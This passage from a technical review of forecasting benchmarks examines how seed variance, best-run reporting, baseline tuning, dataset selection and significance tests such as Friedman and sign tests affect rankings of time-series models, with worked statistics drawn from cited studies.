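| ETTh1 | 0.417 ± 0.006 | 0.412 ± 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| ETTh2 | 0.358 ± 0.004 | 0.363 ± 0.003 | 0.005 | 1.7 |
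| Weather | 0.232 ± 0.003 | 0.228 ± 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| Electricity | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.170 ± 0.003 | 0.005 | 1.7 |
| Traffic | 0.420 ± 0.008 | 0.434 ± 0.006 | 0.014 | 2.4 |

With three runs per model, a gap is significant at the 5% level only if t exceeds about 2.8. Only the gap on ETTm1 meets this threshold. The gap on Traffic is larger, but so is the spread between runs. The other gaps may be real, but three runs are too few to establish them.

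Pan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LeapTS*, found much less variation in their own model over five seeds. Their ± values are confidence intervals. On ETTm1 the MSE is 0.243, with half-widths of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005 at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. If these are ordinary t intervals for the mean of five runs, the standard deviation is about 0.0024. On ETTh1 and Electricity the 95% half-width rounds to 0.000, so by the same calculation the standard deviation is below about 0.0004.

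The LeapTS figures are not directly comparable with those for TimeFT, because they average five short horizons, from 18 to 60 steps, instead of the usual four. Averaging also hides variation. If results at different horizons vary independently and by the same amount, an average over four horizons has half the standard deviation of the result at a single horizon.

Even within the LeapTS experiments, how much the seed matters depends on the dataset. On ETTh1, LeapTS scores 0.316 and the next best model, PatchTST, scores 0.321. This gap is at least ten times the 95% half-width for LeapTS, so the choice of seed for LeapTS hardly matters. On ETTh2, LeapTS and a model called AMD both score 0.197, and the half-width for LeapTS is 0.003, so another set of seeds could put either model ahead. Pan and colleagues give no intervals for the other models, whose scores may vary more.

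Brigato and colleagues list no standard deviations, but they give both the mean and the lowest error of three runs, which is enough for a rough estimate. For normally distributed errors, the lowest of three lies 0.846 standard deviations below the mean on average. Dividing the difference between mean and lowest MSE by 0.846, and averaging over the four horizons, gives these standard deviations for a single horizon:

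| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| ETTm1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| ETTh2 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| ETTm2 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Weather | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Each estimate comes from only twelve runs, so the numbers are imprecise, but DLinear clearly varies least. Because it is linear, its squared training error has no separate local minima where different starting weights could get stuck. TimeMixer varies by 0.019 on ETTm1, more than most published gaps on that dataset. Since the spread differs between models, a comparison needs a standard deviation measured separately for each model, not only for the new one.

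### The mean and the best run

Some papers report the best of several runs instead of the mean. Like choosing a lookback window on test error, this makes the reported error too low. For normally distributed errors, the expected distance below the mean grows with the number of runs:

| Number of runs | In standard deviations | If s = 0.002 | If s = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0017 | 0.0042 |
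| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0023 | 0.0058 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0031 | 0.0077 |

Suppose two models are equally good and both have s = 0.005. If a paper reports the best of ten runs for one and the mean for the other, the first model's error will appear about 0.008 lower. Reporting the best of the same number of runs for both removes this advantage, but still favours the model whose error varies more, since its lowest error lies further below its mean.

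In Brigato and colleagues' results, which model ranks first can depend on whether models are compared by their mean MSE across runs or by their best run. On Exchange, averaged over the four horizons, TimeXer has the lowest mean MSE (0.697, against 0.700 for iTransformer), but iTransformer has the lowest best-run MSE (0.662, against 0.667 for TimeXer). On PedestrianCounts, PatchTST has the lowest mean MSE, 0.0008 below TimeMixer (both round to 0.292), but TimeMixer has the lowest best-run MSE (0.286, against 0.289 for PatchTST).

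The fair way to pick one of several runs is by validation error, as with the lookback window. If validation and test errors have correlation ρ across seeds, the chosen run's expected test error is only ρ times as far below the mean as the table implies. With ten runs, s = 0.005 and ρ = 0.3, the expected gain is 0.002 instead of 0.008. Researchers who select runs this way should do so for every model and state how many runs they trained.

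### Runs that fail

Sometimes a run does not just score a little worse but goes badly wrong, and the mean then describes none of the runs. Averaged over the four horizons, TimeMixer's MSE on Exchange has a mean of 33,705 and a best value of 1.40 in Brigato and colleagues' table. PatchTST on BeijingAir, a dataset of air-quality measurements, has 0.864 and 0.576. Both differences come almost entirely from one horizon. TimeXer has a similar problem on BenzeneConcentration, another environmental dataset:

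| Model and dataset | Horizon | Mean MSE of three runs | Lowest | Sum of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer, Exchange | 336 | 134,815 | 1.578 | 404,443 |
| PatchTST, BeijingAir | 96 | 1.667 | 0.518 | 4.483 |
| TimeXer, BenzeneConcentration | 96 | 0.329 | 0.012 | 0.974 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, since the three errors add up to three times the mean. At least one TimeMixer run must have had an MSE above 202,000, but we can't tell from the table whether one run failed or two. Brigato and colleagues describe TimeMixer as the only model with convergence problems, but the other two cases look like milder failures. At the three longer horizons on BeijingAir, PatchTST's mean and lowest errors differ by at most 0.004.

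A single failure can distort a model's average across a whole benchmark. TimeMixer's average MSE over all 14 datasets is 2,408, compared with 0.57 to 0.80 for the other four models. Using only the best runs lowers TimeMixer's average to 0.76 but hides the risk that a single training run on Exchange will fail.

It is best to define a failed run before looking at test results, using only training and validation data. For example, a run might count as failed if its loss becomes infinite or its validation error exceeds that of the seasonal naive forecast. A forecaster could apply the same rule in practice and retrain with a new seed. The paper can then report the mean of the successful runs, the number of failures, and the mean of all runs. Removing a run because of its test error would be another way of choosing the best run. A run that passes the rule but fails on the test data has to stay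 in the results, because a forecaster could not have rejected it in time.

The median is a useful addition because one failure among three runs cannot move it far. But it does not measure how often runs fail, and a few seeds are too few to estimate that rate reliably. A model with a 10% failure rate has a 73% chance of completing three runs without a failure, and a 35% chance of completing ten. Three successes in three runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

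Leaving out failed cases favours the models that fail most. In MarathonTS, training failed for 2.2% of the prediction models that Varshavskiy and colleagues tried to train on artificial data, because the artificial series contained only one of the classes to be predicted. These cases made up 31% of the total for Timestral but only 2% for Diffusion-TS. The main analysis gives each missing case either the score expected by chance or the lowest score of any method in the same test, whichever is worse. When Varshavskiy and colleagues left the missing cases out instead, Timestral rose from 24th place to 21st. The leading group stayed the same, so the rule had little effect on the conclusions here. Repeating the analysis under a second rule is an easy way to check whether the rule matters.

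### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of the seed noise s to the gap d that the researchers want to detect. A standard calculation gives the number of runs per model:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true gap of size d in 80% of experiments. Rounded up, the formula gives:

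| Standard deviation s | d = 0.001 | d = 0.003 | d = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 393 | 44 | 4 |
| 0.009 | 1,272 | 142 | 13 |

Detecting a gap of 0.003 between two models takes seven runs per model if the standard deviation across seeds, s, is 0.002, but 44 if s is 0.005. Leads of 0.001 are common among the best models, but detecting one takes more runs than most budgets allow unless the models' scores vary very little between seeds.

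The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that their errors are normally distributed, that no runs fail, and that both models have the same known standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, s_A² + s_B² replaces 2s². Researchers have to estimate s from the runs, so small experiments need more runs than the formula gives. A t-test needs 9 runs where the formula gives 7, and the table's entries of 1 and 2 are too low to use. With the usual three, five or ten runs per model, a t-test reaches 80% power only for gaps of at least about 3.1, 2.0 or 1.3 standard deviations, respectively. For three runs at s = 0.005, the gap must be at least about 0.015.

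Researchers often use the same list of seeds for every model and compare the results seed by seed. Pairing of this kind made a large difference for test periods, because a hard period raises the error of every model. Seeds are different. Seed 7 is not hard or easy in itself, and it gives two networks of different shapes unrelated starting weights. If the errors of the two models have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of pairs needed is

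$$n \approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

With ρ near zero, pairing has no benefit. In small experiments it reduces power somewhat, because a paired test has fewer degrees of freedom. With three runs per model, t has to exceed 4.3 in a paired test, compared with 2.8 in an unpaired one.

Pairing is more likely to help when a researcher changes one component and keeps the rest of the network. Both versions can then start with the same weights in their common layers and train on the windows in the same order, if the code uses a separate random number generator for each purpose. If this raises ρ to 0.5, the 44 runs in the example above fall to 22. Researchers can check the correlation in their own results before relying on it. In any comparison, fixing a common list of seeds in advance also prevents anyone from picking favourable seeds afterwards.

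### Combining the runs into one forecast

The networks from different seeds can also work together. In a seed ensemble, K networks forecast the same window and the code averages their forecasts. For a true value y, single forecasts ŷ_k and their average ȳ, the squared error of the ensemble is

$$(\bar y-y)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k-y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the ensemble's MSE is at most the average MSE of its members. Suppose two networks forecast 1.0 and 1.4 and the true value is 1.1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, but their average forecast of 1.2 has a squared error of 0.01. The gain is largest when the members disagree, so an unstable model benefits more than DLinear. One diverged network can ruin the average, and using the median of the forecasts instead protects against that.

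An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, so its score should appear beside the scores of ensembles of the other models, or in a separate row. Windmann and colleagues handle this well by treating ensembling as a separate method and comparing it with a single model of the same architecture. One ensemble also gives only one score, so a researcher has to train several ensembles from separate sets of seeds to measure how much the score depends on the seeds.

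### Why more seeds cannot replace more data

All the runs of a model usually share one training period and one test period. Averaging over more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the error in that test period, but not of the error in the next one. If the true gap between two models varies from period to period with a standard deviation of σ, a comparison based on one period and n runs per model has a standard error of

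$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

as an estimate of the average gap over all periods. With σ = 0.006 and s = 0.005, five runs give 0.0068. Fifty runs give 0.0061, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.006. Five runs on each of two independent test periods would give 0.0048, with a fifth of the computation that fifty runs on one period require.

Varshavskiy and colleagues ran ten seeds on each of nine datasets but treated the dataset as the unit in their overall tests. If one method beats another on all nine, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. Testing every method in the main run against every other involves 552 comparisons, and correcting for that many requires a p-value near 0.0001. No pair of methods could reach that level with nine datasets, however many seeds were run on each.

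## Tuning and comparing models trained on the benchmark

To show that a new model is an improvement, a researcher needs the errors of existing models (baselines) for comparison. The researcher can take those errors from earlier papers, run the baselines with default settings, or tune the baselines before running them. This choice often changes a baseline's error by more than the difference in error between the leading models.

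### Three sources of baseline numbers

Copying a score from an earlier paper avoids rerunning the model, and a model's developers usually know how to get the best results from it. But the copied score depends on the earlier paper's lookback window and test loader, and repeats any misprints. It may also be unclear which version of the model produced it. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that papers report from 462 to 133,600 parameters for FITS on Electricity at L = 720, while the default FITS code gives 11,826 at H = 96 and 21,024 at H = 720. For PhaseFormer on Traffic, the paper lists 1,156 parameters, but the released script builds networks with about 38,700 or 276,000. They could not determine which configuration produced the published Traffic scores.

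Rerunning every baseline puts all the models on the same data and test code. To save work, researchers often use unified settings, with one lookback window and sometimes one network size for all. *TimeCF*, for instance, gives every model 96 steps in the name of fair competition (*TimeCF* (2025) includes DLinear and PatchTST among its baselines). Unified settings suit some models better than others. TSLib, a widely used code library and benchmark, tested 12 models both with unified settings and after a search for each model. The same three models led both times, with these average MSEs, as summarised by Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*:

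| Model | Unified settings | After a search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 7% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 16% |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18% |

The search moves PatchTST from third place to first and iTransformer from first to third.

Tuning every baseline takes the most compute of any option, but some recent papers do it. *ReNF* (2025) searches over lookbacks of 336, 512 and 720 steps for all its models, including DLinear. *MSAR* (2026) adds a comparison that tunes its own model and five baselines over the same search space for lookback, width, depth and learning rate. MSAR has the lowest average MSE on three of the four ETT datasets, but DUET beats it on ETTh2.

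### DLinear on Weather in seven papers

The score of DLinear on Weather at H = 96 shows how much depends on the source of a baseline. Brigato and colleagues collected it from the papers that introduced six well-known models and added their own results:

| Paper | MSE with unified settings | MSE after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (2022) | – | 0.176 |
| PatchTST (2023) | – | 0.176 |
| TimesNet (2023) | 0.196 | – |
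| iTransformer (2024) | 0.196 | – |
| TimeMixer (2024) | 0.195 | 0.176 |
| TimeXer (2024) | 0.196 | – |
| Brigato and colleagues (2025) | 0.198 | 0.168 |

The higher number comes from the TimesNet paper, which set the lookback window to 96 steps for all models. Zeng and colleagues had already warned that DLinear underfits with lookback windows shorter than 336 steps. Most papers still compare models at 96 steps, as Abdelmalak (2025) notes in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, which also plots error against lookback for this dataset and horizon.

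A model's apparent advantage depends on which baseline score it is compared with. In the 2025 search, PatchTST scored 0.146 on the same task, which is 26% below a DLinear score of 0.196 but only 13% below one of 0.168. About half of the apparent advantage over the 0.196 score comes from DLinear's settings.

More tuning would probably not help DLinear much here. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted an unrestricted linear map with 720 inputs by least squares and also obtained 0.168. Since DLinear can only express linear maps, the remaining gap to PatchTST probably reflects a real difference between the models.

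### Tuning budgets

A tuning budget is the number of settings, or trials, that a search may try for each model. If a search draws settings at random, the chance that n trials include at least one from the best fraction q of the search space is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

For the best 5% of settings, this gives:

| Trials | Chance of trying one of the best 5% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
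| 30 | 79% |
| 40 | 87% |

Published tuning budgets span most of this range. Qiu and colleagues tried up to eight settings per model in their benchmark, TFB. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* allows 30 trials for each dataset and horizon. Search software such as Optuna usually does better than random search because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

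The size of the search space also matters, since the best 5% of a huge space can still include mediocre combinations of settings. MARO uses 30 trials to search about a dozen settings with millions of possible combinations. The 2025 search by Brigato and colleagues had 384 combinations for most models, so its 40 trials could cover about a tenth of them.

Models given the same number of tuning trials may not complete the same number. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, gave six models 20 trials each on ETTh1, Weather and Electricity at H = 96, with the lookback fixed at 96 steps. On Electricity, 17 of TimeMixer's 20 trials ran out of memory, while Autoformer lost only two. TimeMixer did best on ETTh1, and Crossformer did best on Weather and Electricity. TimeMixer's poor score on Electricity (0.175,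 against 0.135 for Crossformer) may therefore reflect the graphics card's memory limit as much as the model's forecasting ability. Papers should report how many trials finished as well as how many were started.

Tuning also leaves untouched any design choice outside the search space. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, examined one that papers often fail to mention. A global model uses the same parameters for every series, while a hybrid model adds some parameters for each individual series. They found from its code that TimeMixer is a hybrid, whereas iTransformer is global. They then built the missing version of each and tested all four with 96 past steps and three seeds:

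| MSE at H = 96 | TimeMixer, hybrid (original) | iTransformer, global (original) | TimeMixer, global | iTransformer, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.139 |
| Weather | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.154 |

TimeMixer performs better than iTransformer on both datasets when each model keeps its original form. If the two models are of the same kind, iTransformer performs better on both datasets, whichever kind is used. The extra parameters do not always help, and on Traffic they raise iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435. Moretti and colleagues also report that properly configured simple networks match or outperform complex ones.

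### Five champions in one search

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe long-term forecasting research as a game in which small reductions in average error determine which model is state of the art. Many papers claim that status for their models. Brigato and colleagues counted how often five leading models ranked first in the papers that introduced them, then tested all five under the same conditions.

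The February 2025 version of the study by Brigato, Morand and colleagues compares five models on 14 datasets and reports over 3,500 trained networks. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), compares eight models, again on 14 datasets, and reports about 5,000 trained networks for the hyperparameter searches alone. Both versions conclude that slight changes to the setup can overturn claims of progress. The scores and tests discussed below come from the 2025 version.

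Seven of the 14 datasets were the usual ones, excluding Traffic. The other seven were larger and included recordings of brain activity, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian numbers. For these, the code took one window every 100 steps to speed up training.

Each search ran 40 trials and varied the lookback window, learning rate, number of layers and network width. The main text gives a lookback range of 96 to 512 steps, but the appendix lists 96, 192, 336 and 720. The appendix also mentions memory problems at L = 720, so the upper limit was probably 720. TimeMixer had a smaller range of layers and widths because of its high memory use. Each trial could run for up to 15 epochs, and the software stopped unpromising ones early. Three final runs then used the settings with the lowest validation error, each with a different seed.

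One search appears to have covered all four horizons, given the number of networks trained. Running 40 trials for each of five models on each of 14 datasets produces 2,800 networks, and the final runs add 840. A separate search for each horizon would have needed 11,200 trials.

The next table sets the claims beside the results. The claimed shares count each combination of dataset and horizon in the original papers. The last column counts the datasets on which each model had the lowest mean MSE over the four horizons:

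| Model | Claimed first places, MSE | Claimed first places, MAE | Datasets won in the 2025 search, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 16.7% | 3 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 59.4% | 3 |
| TimeMixer, unified settings | 93.8% | 100% | – |
| TimeMixer, tuned | 81.2% | 81.2% | 3 |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 47.2% | 2 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 60.7% | 3 |

The count corrects a misprint in the main results table, which gives TimeMixer the same scores on Electricity as on ETTm2. Another table lists TimeMixer's Electricity MSE as 0.156, which ranks it first on that dataset. On BenzeneConcentration, TimeMixer beats DLinear only in the fifth decimal place.

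The claimed shares can exceed 80% for several models because each paper used its own choice of baselines. The TimeXer paper, for example, omitted TimeMixer, which was already available. When all five models are compared together, their average MSE ranks range from 2.93 to 3.21, and models of equal quality would each average 3. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer tie for first at 2.93.

### How averages choose the winner

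iTransformer has the lowest average MSE over all 14 datasets, 0.570 against 0.712 for TimeXer, but almost all of this lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. On that dataset, iTransformer scores 1.69 and TimeXer, the next best, 3.65. Without it, iTransformer's average lead shrinks from 0.142 to 0.003 (0.483 against 0.486), and even this small lead disappears if the averages use each model's best run instead of its mean.

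A plain average gives the most weight to the datasets with the largest errors. MotorImagery makes up 41% of DLinear's total error, BenzeneConcentration less than 0.1%. Three ways of comparing iTransformer with PatchTST on the same 14 scores give three different impressions:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average MSE | iTransformer has 23% lower error |
| Geometric mean of the error ratios | iTransformer has 7% lower error |
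| Number of datasets won | PatchTST wins 8 to 6 |

Halving a model's error on any one dataset lowers the geometric mean of its errors by the same factor, however large the error was. Counting the datasets on which a model wins ignores the size of the differences.

The way a paper groups its datasets also affects how often a model ranks first. Brigato and colleagues note that iTransformer's claimed share of first places by MSE rises from 33.3% to 71.4% when scores are averaged over the horizons and the four ETT datasets count as one. Combining the ETT datasets is reasonable, since they come from only two electrical transformers, but researchers should decide whether to do so before seeing the results.

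A single dataset also explains why leaving out one horizon at a time produced three different winners. That experiment averaged over the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange. On Exchange, DLinear scores 2.21 at H = 336, about twice the error of the others, but 0.57 at H = 720, less than 40% of theirs. Dropping H = 336 removes its worst result and keeps its best. If Exchange is left out instead, PatchTST wins whichever horizon is missing:

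| Horizon left out | PatchTST, five datasets | TimeXer, five datasets | Winner with Exchange included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.335 | 0.343 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.320 | 0.326 | TimeXer |
| 336 | 0.308 | 0.316 | DLinear |
| 720 | 0.291 | 0.299 | iTransformer |

Exchange is a poor dataset for comparing these models. At H = 96, all five tuned networks have higher errors (0.093 to 0.107) than the 0.081 that Ait Yahia and colleagues obtained by repeating the last value.

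### Choosing datasets that favour a model

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much a favourable choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They tested 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on 13 datasets, most of them monthly, quarterly or yearly. They then ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets and checked which methods came first on at least one subset of a given size.

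Depending on which three datasets were chosen, 7 of the 13 methods could rank first and 12 could reach the top three. With four datasets, a typical number in published studies, 6 methods (46%) could rank first and 10 (77%) could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the number of possible winners by about 40%. Informer could still rank first with five well-chosen datasets, and a convolutional network with six, although both ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th on single datasets.

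These percentages show what someone could achieve by picking the best of several hundred subsets, so they don't mean that a random choice of four datasets would give the wrong winner 46% of the time. They also come from shorter forecasts and a different error measure (symmetric percentage error), so they may differ for long-term benchmarks.

The results of Brigato and colleagues allow the same exercise on long-term forecasts. Four datasets are enough to put any of the five models first:

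| Winner | Four datasets | Average MSE | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018, BenzeneConcentration | 0.499 | TimeMixer, 0.514 |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, Weather, PedestrianCounts | 0.331 | iTransformer, 0.341 |
| iTransformer | ETTh2, Exchange, BeijingAir, MotorImagery | 0.837 | TimeXer, 1.326 |
| TimeMixer | ETTh2, Electricity, BenzeneConcentration, PedestrianCounts | 0.208 | PatchTST, 0.211 |
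| TimeXer | ETTh2, Weather, Exchange, TDBrain | 0.567 | iTransformer, 0.574 |

None of these selections would look suspicious in a paper. A researcher can prevent the problem by fixing the list of datasets before seeing any test results, or by using a complete published collection.

### The Friedman test

Brigato and colleagues built iPatch to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best. It combines two existing designs by applying attention first across variables and then across cycles. It had the best average rank of six models (3.07) and the second-best average MSE and MAE, results that many papers would present as a success.

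The Friedman test checks whether differences in rank are larger than chance would produce. It ranks the k models separately on each of N datasets and adds up the ranks of each model to a total S_j. If all the models were equally good, every total would tend towards N(k + 1)/2, which is 49 for six models and 14 datasets. The test statistic measures how far the totals spread around that value:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12}{Nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_j^2-3N(k+1)$$

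The totals were 52 for DLinear and iTransformer, 50 for TimeMixer, 49 for PatchTST, 48 for TimeXer and 43 for iPatch. Their squares add up to 14,462, so

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12}{588}\times 14{,}462-294=1.14$$

With six models, the statistic must exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value of 0.95 means that six equally good models would produce rank differences at least this large in 95% of such experiments. The calculation needs the rank totals, because average ranks rounded to two decimals give a statistic of 0.85 instead of 1.14.

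### The sign test, checked by hand

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each one wins. If they are equally good, each win is like a coin toss, so the chance of at least w wins in 14 is

$$P(X\ge w)=\frac{1}{2^{14}}\sum_{i=w}^{14}\binom{14}{i}$$

iPatch beat its predecessor iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. The sum for w = 11 is 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470, and 470 divided by 16,384 is 0.029. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this good for iPatch. The two-sided value also counts results that favour iTransformer as strongly:

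| Wins in 14 | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 11 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Brigato and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 and call the difference between iPatch and iTransformer significant. The two-sided value is slightly above the usual threshold. The one-sided value would be appropriate if they had decided in advance to test only whether iPatch was better.

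But they tested all 15 pairs among the six models and marked only this one as significant. If all six were equally good, an average of 15 × 0.057 = 0.86 pairs would have results at least as lopsided as 11 to 3. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value below 0.0033 and therefore at least 13 wins.

The count of 11 wins also depends on two very small margins. iPatch leads by 0.0004 on AustraliaRainfall (0.8489 against 0.8493) and by 0.0005 on ETTh2, where the variation between seeds is far larger. If iPatch had lost either one, the two-sided p-value would have risen to 0.18. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, but iPatch's wins include all four ETT datasets, which come from only two electrical transformers. Counting each transformer once leaves 9 wins in 12, with a two-sided p-value of 0.15. The evidence that iPatch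 improves on iTransformer is therefore suggestive at best.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A Friedman p-value of 0.95 means that the ranks on these 14 datasets are compatible with the models being equally good. It is not strong evidence that they are, because with so few datasets the ranks could also be compatible with sizeable differences.

Suppose one model is better than another on 70% of all datasets. In a comparison on 14 datasets, it must win on at least 12 for a two-sided sign test to be significant at the 5% level, which would happen in only 16% of experiments. Detecting this advantage with 80% probability takes about 50 datasets. With six models and 14 datasets, the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up to the Friedman test, requires two average ranks to differ by about 2.0. The largest difference here was 0.64.

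Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error is less than half that of any of the other four published models, but in the Friedman test this counts no more than a lead in the fifth decimal place. To argue that two models are practically equal, a researcher would have to state in advance how large a difference matters, for example 2% of the error, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

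Models with equal errors may not be interchangeable. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compares many networks from different families trained on the same data and finds that equally accurate ones can forecast different paths for the same series. A user who cares about the timing of a peak may have good reason to prefer one of them.

### Objections to the study

One objection Brigato and colleagues anticipate is that their search was too limited to find each model's best performance. They reply that they did not aim for a definitive ranking, and that imperfect results would only support their view by showing how easily the setup changes the order. This reply defends the claim that rankings are fragile better than the claim that the newer models offer little improvement, because a poor search adds noise that can hide a real advantage.

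As one of two checks on the search, they repeated it for four models on ten datasets at H = 96 and mostly obtained similar errors. The exceptions were PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration, where single training runs also appear to have failed.

The other check compares their scores with those in the original papers. On the ETT datasets, PatchTST averages 0.336 in their search and 0.338 in its own paper. That average hides large deviations, which become visible beside the PatchTST scores that Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce from the PhaseFormer paper, where every model received 720 steps:

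| PatchTST, average MSE | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 search | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.394 | 0.156 | 0.336 |
| PhaseFormer paper | 0.420 | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.251 | 0.342 |

The search gives errors about 10% higher on ETTh2 and ETTm1, and 38% lower on ETTm2. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the ETTm2 result, because DLinear scores 0.108 there at H = 96, while the linear map that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted by least squares scores 0.162. A different split or scaling would explain the gap, although the paper mentions neither. The five models can still be compared with each other if they all ran through the same code, but their ETTm2 scores can't be compared with those in other papers. Because the errors on ETTh2 and ETTm1 are higher, a reader could also object that PatchTST might have done better.

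A second objection is to the choice of models. The 2025 version covers recent leaders of TSLib but omits N-BEATS, even though it criticises other papers for the same omission and lists N-BEATS among TSLib's top three. The 2026 version partly addresses this by adding baselines from the most active families of architectures. According to Moretti and colleagues, it finds that no architecture significantly outperforms the others in a fair comparison. The choice of datasets is also open to criticism because Traffic, where some recent models have their largest reported leads, is missing.

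Brigato and colleagues also argue that doing consistently well on particular kinds of data does not make a model the best overall. They looked for a rule that would match models to datasets and found none. PatchTST, which ignores relations between variables, did about as well as iTransformer, which uses them, regardless of how similar a dataset's variables were.

MotorImagery may still be an exception worth understanding. At H = 96, the three models that use attention across variables have the lowest errors (0.42 for iPatch, 0.47 for iTransformer and 1.27 for TimeXer), while the other three have errors between 2.05 and 2.73. Brigato and colleagues recommend looking for more datasets that separate models this clearly, since most commonly used datasets do not.

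## Running and ranking pretrained forecasting models

Users of a pretrained forecasting model download fixed weights and forecast without any training, so they have no weight initialization, shuffling or dropout to repeat with another seed. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, reran three models without random sampling on a second machine, and the errors agreed to about two parts in 100,000. The developers used a seed when they trained the model, but a user who has only one set of weights cannot measure how much another seed would have changed those weights.

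Other settings now matter more. The user decides how many past steps to pass to the model and, if the model outputs a probability distribution, how many samples to draw from it. The user also needs to know whether the model saw the test data during pretraining. Papers often omit these details, as do the public leaderboards, which rank submitted models on a fixed collection of datasets. The field has many models, and much of the evidence about them comes from these leaderboards. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists 22 pretrained models published in leading conferences and journals within a few years, and the GIFT-Eval leaderboard displayed 170 entries in November 2026.

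### How much history the model receives

Sikder and Pillutla measured the effect of history length on four open models: TimesFM-2.5, Toto, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt, a version of Chronos that predicts quantiles directly instead of sampling. They ran each model twice on GIFT-Eval, once with the history length in the benchmark's reference notebook for that model and once with only the last 512 steps. GIFT-Eval has 97 configurations, each combining one dataset, one sampling rate and one horizon. Sikder and Pillutla used the 70 with a median series length of at least 1,024 steps.

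For each configuration i, they divided the MASE at 512 steps by the MASE at the documented length, and averaged these ratios geometrically:

$$\text{change} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{70}\sum_{i=1}^{70}\ln\frac{\text{MASE}_i(512)}{\text{MASE}_i(\text{documented})}\right)-1$$

| Model | Documented history, in steps | Change in error at 512 steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | up to 15,360 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
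| Toto | up to 4,096 | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

The first three effects remain significant after a correction for testing four models. The experiment does not establish an effect for Chronos-Bolt. For TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, the error rose on 64 of the 70 configurations. Two newer models lost even more, TimesFM-3 by 31.8% (interval 5% to 69%) and Timestral by 28.9% (6% to 54%). These intervals are wide, and Sikder and Pillutla ran the two models on only 12 configurations.

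On the same 70 configurations, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval differ by 11.8% from best to worst. The estimated effects of shortening the history are larger than that for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, but their intervals start near 4%, so the experiment does not prove that either effect exceeds the top-ten range. Leaving out the three related bizitobs datasets lowers the estimates to 6.7% for TimesFM-2.5 and 9.3% for Toto.

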